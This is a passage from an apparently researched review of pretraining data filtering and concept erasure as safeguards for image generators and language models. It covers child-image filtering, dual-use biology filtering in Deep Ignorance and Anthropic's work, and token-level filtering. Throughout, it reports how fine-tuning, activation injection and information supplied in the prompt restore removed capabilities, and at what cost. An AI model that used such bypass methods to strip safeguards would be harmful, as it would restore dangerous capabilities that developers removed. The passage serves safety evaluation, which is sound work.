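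The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M and 26.7% of LAION-Face. The researchers estimate that it left at least 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. The same estimates imply that most of the removed pictures were false positives, since only about a quarter of those from CC3M and two fifths of those from LAION-Face showed a child.

### Twin models and a measure of difficulty

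For each collection, Creţu and colleagues trained two models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both models had the same settings and starting weights, and the researchers kept the order of the data and the random noise as similar as they could. As a result, the two models often produced images with nearly the same composition, clothing and pose from the same prompt, but with an older person in the filtered model's image.

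The researchers trained only the network that removes noise and used OpenAI's pretrained CLIP as the text encoder, so the filter did not change what CLIP had learned about children.

More than 1,100 people recruited online judged the pictures, at least three per picture. They rated their confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses from −3 to 3, and any positive rating counted as a success.

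The researchers converted the success rate into a difficulty, which is the smallest number of independent attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If a fraction *r* of pictures succeed, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 23%, for example, eleven attempts give a 94.4% chance and twelve give 95.7%, so the difficulty is 12.

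When *r* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*r*, so a filter would have to reduce the success rate to about three in a million to force a user to make a million attempts. The researchers also calculate the total time, which is the time spent altering the model plus *n* times the time needed to make and check one picture. The developer of a closed-weight model wants *n* to be enormous, while the developer of an open-weight model wants altering it to take nearly as long as training a new one.

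### Older subjects, but only a dozen attempts

Filtering made the proxy harder to produce, but not nearly enough. The table shows the number of attempts and how much older raters judged the subjects to be than those generated by the otherwise identical unfiltered model, after adjusting for image style and quality.

| Filtered model | Attempts, CC3M | Attempts, LAION-Face | Added age, CC3M | Added age, LAION-Face |
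|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written in advance | 12 | 9 | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Prompts improved automatically | 9 | 7 | 6.5 years | 6.6 years |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures | 1 more than unfiltered twin | same as unfiltered twin | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

The filter's most substantial effect was to raise the average perceived age in successful pictures from about 7.5 to about 15. The detector may have mostly missed teenagers, who are hard to tell from adults, or the models may have been unable to extrapolate far below the ages they had seen most often. Either way, the number of attempts understates the protection for young children, because pictures of 17-year-olds and 5-year-olds both count as successes.

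Fine-tuning removed most of this protection. The researchers used 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, not selected for showing glasses, and trained for 16 minutes on one graphics processor. Counting repeats, this training used about 40,000 pictures, roughly 0.02% of the number used in the model's original training on LAION-Face. After fine-tuning, the subjects still looked about three years older.

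Offenders also use fine-tuning methods such as DreamBooth to copy the likeness of a real child. Creţu and colleagues found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models on this task. This evidence is weaker, since it covers the likenesses of only three child actors, rated by five members of the research team, but nothing in it suggests that filtering helps.

The researchers conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. The claim about open-weight models is slightly too strong, given the remaining age gap, but protection that can be overcome in 16 minutes is not worth much. The claim about closed-weight models applies to filtering alone. A company that also checks prompts and suspends accounts might catch some people during the extra attempts, though a determined offender can open several accounts.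 The researchers did not test such combinations.

The extent to which these results apply to real abuse imagery depends on how well children wearing glasses serve as a proxy. The researchers chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look. But glasses cover a small part of the face, and the study's pictures mostly showed clothed people from the shoulders up. Abuse imagery can involve whole bodies and particular poses, and may not show a face at all, so it might be harder for a model to generate than a child with glasses. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but cannot test it, because the experiment that would settle the question is illegal.

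The models were also small by commercial standards. They produced pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and the larger collection had tens of millions of images, whereas a commercial developer would use billions. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because the same filter would miss more pictures of children in a larger collection and the model would be better at combining concepts. The lower figures for LAION-Face fit this prediction. But LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter had a lower recall on it, so size may not be the reason. The results from Sethi and colleagues suggest that the variety of the remaining pictures would matter more than their number.

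### Perfect filtering and an unknown character

The filter in these experiments missed thousands of children, so a better detector might have given a better result. To find out what a perfect detector could achieve, the researchers needed a subject that was certainly absent from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training.

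Prompting the model with Sprigatito's name or any of 20 descriptions of the character, each tried five times, did not produce a recognisable picture of it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito. Afterwards, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses, a combination the fine-tuning was not meant to teach.

The name contains *gatito*, Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped the attack. When the researchers scrambled the name and fine-tuned only the noise-removing network, the model learned the character but could not reliably add glasses. When they fine-tuned the text encoder too, it succeeded in 85 of 100 pictures. The original name therefore made the attack a little simpler but was not essential.

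This is encouraging for closed-weight models, since complete removal kept ordinary prompts from working where a 94% filter had not. Open-weight models are still at risk, because somebody with a few hundred pictures could teach the model what was missing. But a cartoon character with a fixed appearance is much easier to teach than the whole range of human childhood, and the model had already been trained on cats and cartoons. The test shows that perfect filtering can fail, but not how much effort it would take to undo it for a broad category.

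### Playgrounds and mothers

Creţu and colleagues first looked for damage using CMMD, a standard quality score that measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from real pictures with the same descriptions. They calculated it on four sets of test images for each pair of models. Six of the eight comparisons showed no significant change, and the other two, both for the CC3M model, were about 3% and 5% worse. From these scores alone, a developer could easily have reported that filtering did almost no damage.

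The researchers then asked each model for 50 pictures of a "playground", a "woman" and a "mother", all of which often appear with children.

- **Playground:** On LAION-Face, raters' confidence that the picture showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. On CC3M there was no significant change. Every LAION-Face picture contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, which would have left plenty of empty ones.
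- **Mother:** Mothers looked 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face, where they were also more likely to appear as a painting or other artwork. Yet on CC3M the filtered model was better at producing an adult woman when asked for a mother, perhaps because fewer children appeared in the pictures it had learned from.
- **Woman:** Women did not become significantly older or harder to generate on either collection, but on LAION-Face they too appeared more often in artworks.

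Some of this damage might have come from harmless pictures that the filter removed by mistake, so the researchers trained more models using more precise detectors. On LAION-Face, the false positive rate fell from 18.1% to 7.8% with almost no loss of recall. Generated mothers were no longer significantly older and women no longer appeared more often in artworks, but the playgrounds did not recover. On CC3M, models trained with the more precise filter generated significantly fewer playgrounds than models trained without a filter, while the original filter had caused no significant drop. Greater precision therefore repaired some of the losses, but correctly removing pictures of children still removes much of what appears alongside them.

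An average quality score can miss such losses for two reasons. First, if 25 of 5,000 test captions mention a playground, a model could fail on all of them and still do as well as before on the other 99.5% of the test. Second, a picture of a 50-year-old mother is a good picture of a mother when judged alone, so the bias is visible only across many pictures of the same subject. An unchanged benchmark score is therefore good evidence against general damage, but it doesn't show that filtering caused no losses. To show that, a developer would also have to test the subjects that most often occur alongside the removed one.

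The researchers trained only one filtered model of each kind on each collection, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. They expect larger collections to retain enough pictures of playgrounds for a model to learn from. The change in how mothers look would be harder to avoid, because a filter that removes pictures of young mothers more often than those of older ones will distort a collection of any size.

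### Erasing a concept after training

Instead of filtering an image generator's training data, developers can use concept erasure, a form of unlearning meant to stop a trained model from drawing a chosen subject. Some methods fine-tune the model to treat the subject's name as if the prompt were empty. Others directly calculate new weights for the layers that connect words with pictures, so that a celebrity's name, for example, has the same effect as "a person".

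Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on other subjects of the same kind, such as celebrities it had not been made to forget. This imitates a customer who adapts a model without meaning to undo its safeguards. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning for four of the methods.

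| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

ESD and EraseDiff, which rely on fine-tuning, lost nearly all their effect on objects. UCE, which directly edits the layers that link words to pictures, held up very well on celebrities and objects. Its stability on unsafe content means little, because it never removed most of that content. Developers can redirect a celebrity's name, but they can't easily do the same for violence and hatred, which many different words can produce.

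Later studies found similar weaknesses. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, report that harmless fine-tuning often undid safety measures in newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that after one version of ESD had erased golf balls from a generator, fine-tuning on just 50 pictures of other things brought them back. Erasure with a method called Receler lasted throughout the test. They also developed a six-minute treatment to make an existing erasure more durable. It kept Van Gogh's style from returning and made golf balls take about four times as long to return, but it did not help a second version of ESD keep golf balls erased.

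A model can retain erased knowledge even when fine-tuning does not bring it back. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a subject and methods that destroy its ability to draw it. With normal prompts, a model treated with UCE produced the erased subject only 4% of the time, but an automated search for inputs that would bring it back raised the figure to 71%. With STEREO, a more thorough method, the figure rose only from 0% to 6%. However, the model treated with STEREO drew unrelated subjects correctly just 53% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE. Thorough erasure thus reduces other capabilities much as filtering does, and the loss may be larger.

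*M-ErasureBench* (2025) also concludes that current methods disrupt the link between words and pictures without fully removing the subject. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tested models edited with six such methods. They took patterns of activity associated with a subject from the original model and added them to the edited one while it was generating a picture. In the strongest results for each method, this brought back bicycles in 81% to 100% of pictures and nudity in 48% to 77%, but never Monet's style. Random patterns of the same size seldom had any effect. However, the added patterns themselves carry information about the subject, so the test can't prove that the edited model had kept it. It also isn't a realistic attack, since anyone who has the original model can use that instead.

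These studies tested filtering and erasure under unequal conditions. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on pictures of the missing subject, while Suriyakumar and colleagues deliberately left the erased subjects out of their fine-tuning pictures. The second test is much easier to pass, and most erasure methods failed it. A perfectly filtered model should pass, because it has no hidden knowledge of the subject that unrelated training could revive, but a model whose filter missed half a million children might not. Neither approach has yet held up for long against someone who has suitable pictures and wants to restore the subject.

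## Language models trained without dual-use biology

Language models trained on filtered text have resisted fine-tuning for much longer than the filtered image generators did. The main evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory that releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It came out in August 2025 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Its forget domain was dual-use biology, knowledge that helps doctors and vaccine researchers but could also help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a similar experiment, also in August 2025, but did not test fine-tuning.

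### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million web documents to check, so they first used a list of technical terms to decide which ones needed a test that takes more compute. To build the list, they started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A large language model extracted technical terms from some of these papers, then judged whether each term was relevant on its own. The final list had 6,178 terms. Of each term's occurrences across the labelled papers and a set of general biology papers, at least 40% were in the labelled papers.

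About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest could go to a second stage, a classifier that the researchers had made by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text. The classifier processed long documents in pieces and rejected a document if any piece scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a low cut-off reduces the chance of missing targeted text but removes more harmless text.

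The complete two-stage filter used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Generating examples for the classifier took about half of that, and running the classifier over the corpus took less than a third. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also grows with the number of parameters. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the same filter would use less than 0.1% of the training compute.

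The word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were targets. Its precision on ordinary web pages was much lower. The researchers asked a large language model to judge about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and told it to count borderline cases as targets. According to their published totals, it classed only about 11% as targets. If that sample was typical, using the list alone on the whole web corpus would remove roughly 34 million documents, about 30 million of them harmless.

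The classifier also wrongly rejected some documents, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopaedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

### The filtered models and their twin

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model in the same way. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were used in a final stage called annealing, which had a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions. One training run took about five days on 128 high-end graphics processors.

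The two main filtered models differed only in the annealing stage:

- **Strong filter:** the researchers removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- **Weak filter:** they removed the same 8.42% of the web documents, but let the classifier review the flagged annealing documents. This removed 4.96% of them. Documents that the classifier had cleared took their place, so the model still saw a similar amount of science.

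Even the weak filter was therefore crude for most of the training. The researchers also released a model trained with a much more selective filter, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents, but they left that model out of their main tests. Its results would have been the most interesting to a developer who wants to keep as much biology as possible.

### A test that rewards guessing

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology related to biological threats. The questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They test factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work or solve problems that arise during it.

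The test is also seriously flawed because a model could do well by recognising what a correct answer usually looks like, and filtering out biology would not remove that skill. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. Three large language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the questions.

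The researchers made two corrected versions. For the robust version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the rest, so the shortcuts had evidently inflated its score.

In the cloze version, the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for the answer's length, and take the most probable answer as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for answers such as "all of the above", which left 1,076 usable questions.

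A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed multiple-choice examples from its training data. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples that had passed the word list. Both models gained about two points on the robust version, but the ten-point gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

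### What the filtered models lost

The scores below come from O'Brien and colleagues. MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
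| WMDP-Bio, robust version | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

O'Brien and colleagues' filtering lowered scores on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio to nearly random chance, though their summary doesn't limit this result to the cloze version. On the robust multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of that remaining margin may reflect skill at guessing, because the researchers removed only the questions that all three of their test models could guess.

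The drop in scores is unlikely to be due to chance in training, because all four filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. The two additional models, trained with other combinations of the word list and the classifier, scored 35% and 37% on the robust version and between 25% and 26% on the cloze version.

The general scores need more caution. The weakly filtered model seems to beat the unfiltered one by seven points on LAMBADA, but O'Brien and colleagues elsewhere report 51.9% for the unfiltered model, which reduces the lead to about two points. If an unfiltered model's score can vary by almost five points between evaluations, the table is not evidence that filtering improves reading, though it does make a large loss of general capability unlikely.

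The evidence is less clear on how much harmless biology the models kept. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the knowledge the filters were meant to remove. They describe the effect on general performance as minor, but they published the biology scores only as bars in a chart. For MMLU, their tables give only the overall score, and the two biology subjects, virology and medical genetics are just four of its 57 subjects. A model that lost ten points on each of the four would lose only 0.7 points on an average over subjects. The weak filter's almost unchanged MMLU score therefore doesn't rule out a noticeable loss in biology.

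The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter may have done better because the researchers replaced the removed papers with harmless science, though a difference this small could also be chance. A college biology exam does not measure whether a virologist would still find the model useful, and the filter deliberately removed documents containing much of what a virologist needs.

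### Comparison with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking trains small sets of additional weights to keep the model's internal activations the same on ordinary text but turn them in an unrelated direction on harmful text, so that later layers can't use them. The researchers also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to withstand the disturbance.

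Filtering was not clearly better than circuit breaking against people who can only write prompts. Circuit breaking reduced the multiple-choice scores slightly more, and filtering reduced the cloze scores slightly more. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt included 16 solved examples, but filtering did better on average against an automated search for a string of characters that would draw out correct answers. Circuit breaking is also much easier to try, since a developer can add it to a finished model. These results give little reason to prefer filtering for a closed-weight model whose developer is mainly worried about prompts.

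The researchers first fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a customer might when adapting a model for an innocent purpose. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with biological threats, while the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change. This fits the "wrapper" idea that safeguards added after pretraining cover a model's knowledge without removing it.

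For adversarial fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model on two passes through the expert-labelled papers, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. WMDP's creators had drawn its questions from the same collection, so the simulated attacker had almost ideal training data. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report that they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end.

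That is a far better result than for image generators, where 16 minutes of fine-tuning removed most of the protection. The University of Oxford, in *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, called filtering more than ten times as effective as the best earlier methods. The factor refers to how much fine-tuning the safeguard withstood, so it does not mean that the danger fell tenfold. In the same announcement, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, because the filtered models learned some of the missing biology when the researchers taught it to them.

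A more skilful attacker might also have taught the models faster. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment like theirs gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They did not try, for example, the rescaling trick that Rosati and colleagues later described.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to attacks that put solved examples in the prompt or directly manipulated its activations. Manipulating activations had been surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but had not raised their cloze scores, so the researchers suspect that it taught the models a trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

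### Fifty dollars of compute

The main criticism of these results is that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one run costs about $50, based on O'Brien and colleagues' statement that their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. If that time covers all four of their runs on a model, a single full run takes close to ten processor-hours, at about $5 per hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170, which hardly changes the argument.

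The protein paper treats the run as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report a remaining gap. Full recovery may therefore cost more than $50, but probably not enough to stop a determined group.

O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2025. They wrote that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost, but argued that good data would be the bottleneck. The WMDP paper had reported that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material might require even more expertise.

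That figure is probably more than an attacker would have to spend. It includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and WMDP covers cybersecurity as well as biology. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suggest that suitable data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. The biology papers came from PubMed, a database of published medical research, so the experts' main contribution was choosing which ones to include. Once somebody has chosen a set of papers, other people can copy it for almost nothing.

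Some evidence suggests, however, that the selection of documents matters. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the 80,000 documents that their classifier rated most relevant. For the same number of tokens, these restored less knowledge than the expert-labelled papers, especially on the cloze version. An attacker who relied on an automatic search would therefore have needed more text to reach the same score. The researchers expect the difference would be smaller if the attacker had everything the filter removed.

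The two estimates are compatible because they assume different starting points. The $50 estimate is for somebody who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model, and the protein paper states both assumptions. The $200,000 is a rough upper estimate for somebody starting from nothing. Compute would remain the smaller expense even for much larger models. Its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same run on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000.

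An attacker could also download an unfiltered model instead. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, which kept them weaker than other open models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65% on the robust version of WMDP-Bio, compared with 43% for their unfiltered model. Filtering one model therefore offers little protection while better unfiltered ones are freely available, as the continued popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

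### Answers supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues measured how far information in the prompt makes up for missing knowledge. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one of the expert-labelled papers. They intended the questions to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested each model with the abstract in the prompt (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

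The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and almost as well as the unfiltered model with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered model did slightly better because it could combine the abstracts with what it had learned in training.

Circuit breaking was much more effective in the open-book test, because it interferes with a model's processing of the subject whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking could not answer reliably even when the prompt included the abstract. But no defence worked when the researchers combined the open-book test with adversarial fine-tuning, which removes the circuit breaking and lets the model use the prompt to replace the filtered information. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and supply the missing information in this way.

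In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the relevant paper could read it without a model's help. This is reasonable for simple facts, which made up most of their test. It is less reassuring for technical papers that a novice can find but not understand, because a model's explanation might help a great deal. The experiment can't show how well a filtered model would explain such papers or combine several of them, because the researchers gave it a short passage that already contained the answer. This limitation matters more now than when they ran the test, because current models often work as agents that search for information themselves.

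The same weakness could be useful in a closed-weight model. The researchers suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only for trusted users, such as registered scientists. They did not test this arrangement, which would depend on keeping other users from pasting the information into their prompts.

### Training on false papers

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. They reasoned that a model with false beliefs might take longer to correct than an ignorant one. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the expert-labelled papers. One contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the technical content with garbled school-level facts about cells. They then mixed the false papers into the data for the annealing stage.

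Training on the false papers did not work. On the multiple-choice test, the models learned slightly more slowly during adversarial fine-tuning. Under other attacks, the false papers brought no improvement and sometimes made the models less resistant. Some models scored higher on WMDP-Bio than models trained only on filtered data, although nearly all their training text on the subject was wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent set of false beliefs. If the first explanation is right, some of the improvement after adversarial fine-tuning may also reflect better guessing, in which case the filtered models relearned less real biology than their scores suggest.

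### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out a wider range of information, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared scoring methods and chose the small fine-tuned language model, which had an F1 score of 0.94 on their test documents. Adding the list of suspicious names did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the model already caught most of the documents that contained them. They also read some of the flagged documents, which did contain the kind of information they wanted to remove.

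The study compared models trained on filtered data with otherwise identical models trained on unfiltered data, using different filtering thresholds. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The margin over chance (25%) therefore fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a reduction of one third.

The same calculation on all the WMDP-Bio questions gives reductions of 42% for O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter and 46% for their strong one. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic's filter covered more subjects and its model had less knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues also did not mention correcting WMDP for shortcuts. If part of the 8.7 points came from good guessing, which a filter can't remove, the model lost more than a third of its real knowledge.

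At the same threshold, the researchers found no significant loss in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most on harmless chemistry and biology, as one would expect, since these are the capabilities closest to the filtered material. Mathematics results were noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others.

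Chen and colleagues conclude that a filter can separate harmful from harmless data without severely reducing a model's usefulness. Their results support this for a modest reduction in harmful knowledge. However, they chose the threshold of 0.939 after trying several, and reported its results on the same tests. If they chose it partly because it did well on those tests, its scores may be slightly inflated by chance. A new set of questions would have given a fairer estimate. They described the model only as medium-sized and did not say how much of the corpus the filter removed, so other developers can't tell how much text they would have to remove for the same result.

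In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams used different filters and models, so their agreement strengthens the case that filtering can reduce knowledge of a dangerous subject with little measured loss of other abilities. It doesn't strengthen the case for tamper resistance, because Chen and colleagues left for later work the question of how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or adding information to the prompt.

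## Filtering single words instead of whole documents

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. discarded a whole document whenever part of it looked dangerous. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words). They aimed to remove medicine, their proxy for harmful content, while keeping biology.

### Why document filters waste text

A news report about a hospital strike may contain one sentence about a disease. A document filter must either remove the whole report or keep the sentence. Such mixtures are common in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. In the remaining 40% or so, medical tokens made up a tenth of the text or less.

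The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Removing those documents would discard as much non-medical text as medical text, and would leave the medical sentences scattered through the other 82%. Those sentences may matter because models can learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from short quotations in English web pages.

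### Masking and removal

Suppose a filter marks the words "inserted the catheter" in "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling the marked words:

- **Loss masking:** the model still reads the whole sentence, but the training program ignores its errors on the marked words, so it gets no practice at predicting them. It does practise predicting "before" and "lunch" after reading them, and may learn something about catheters that way.
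- **Removal:** the program also replaces each marked token with a placeholder. The model never sees the medical words, but the text it learns from has holes in it.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) had already proposed loss masking, so that a model could understand high-risk text without learning to write it. This is useful for preventing offensive language, but any dangerous knowledge the model gains from the text weakens the protection against misuse.

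Later work suggests that masked words can still affect a model a lot. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about a tenth of a model's training tokens with plausible but wrong words, then masked the loss at those positions. Masking repaired none of the damage, apparently because the model still used the wrong words to predict what came next. Flagging the unreliable words in the input repaired about 40% of it. Wrong words are not the same as dangerous ones, but the result helps explain why removal suppressed medical knowledge better than masking did.

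### Making the labels

Nobody has a large collection of text in which experts have marked every medical word, so Rathi and Radford marked the words with a sparse autoencoder instead. This tool splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They used an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Language models described each feature and judged about 600 to be medical.

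The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then added any neighbouring token that activated at least one, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The second step extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running this procedure on the entire corpus would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on them. The classifier needed the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. The researchers trained one small language model to read from left to right and another to read from right to left. Half of the training text came from medical papers. A simple classifier took the internal states of both models as input.

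The final version had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model from the ModernBERT family, which O'Brien and colleagues had also used. The document classifier scored higher, at 0.941. But that score measures only how accurately it sorted documents, and half the text in the documents it flagged was harmless.

### What the models lost

The researchers first compared token filters and document filters on models with 521 million parameters. They varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a model at each setting, and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. When the two kinds of filter raised loss on medical papers by the same amount, the token filter raised loss on biology papers less.

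At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

At this size, however, the token and document filters preserved the subjects the researchers wanted to keep about equally well. The token filters' advantage was that they removed more medicine. The evidence that they also spare more biology comes from the loss of the smaller models, and nobody has shown how much that difference would matter to a biologist. Rathi and Radford also counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, which helped the filter's results because losing those subjects did not count as damage to biology.

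The loss is easier to see in the models' written answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking said bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another language model rated answers from token-filtered models as much less correct, though the paper gives the drop as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering damaged the answers less. On ordinary requests unrelated to medicine, all the models performed about equally well.

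### Effective compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into training compute. They estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text as the filtered model, then divided the filtered model's training compute by that amount. The result is the effective compute slowdown.

In an invented example, unfiltered models of increasing size have these losses on medical text:

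| Training compute | Medical loss |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.0 |
| 10 units | 3.5 |
| 100 units | 3.0 |
| 1,000 units | 2.5 |

A filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute has a loss of 3.5 on medical text. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, or 1% of the compute, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10 = 100.

For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Larger models received proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolating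 below the measured range and is less certain than the 30-fold one.

The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filter. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects. If so, larger models lose more when a subject is filtered out. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

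Filtering also has to start early. When loss masking began only after the first 40% of a training run, the slowdown was about ten times smaller.

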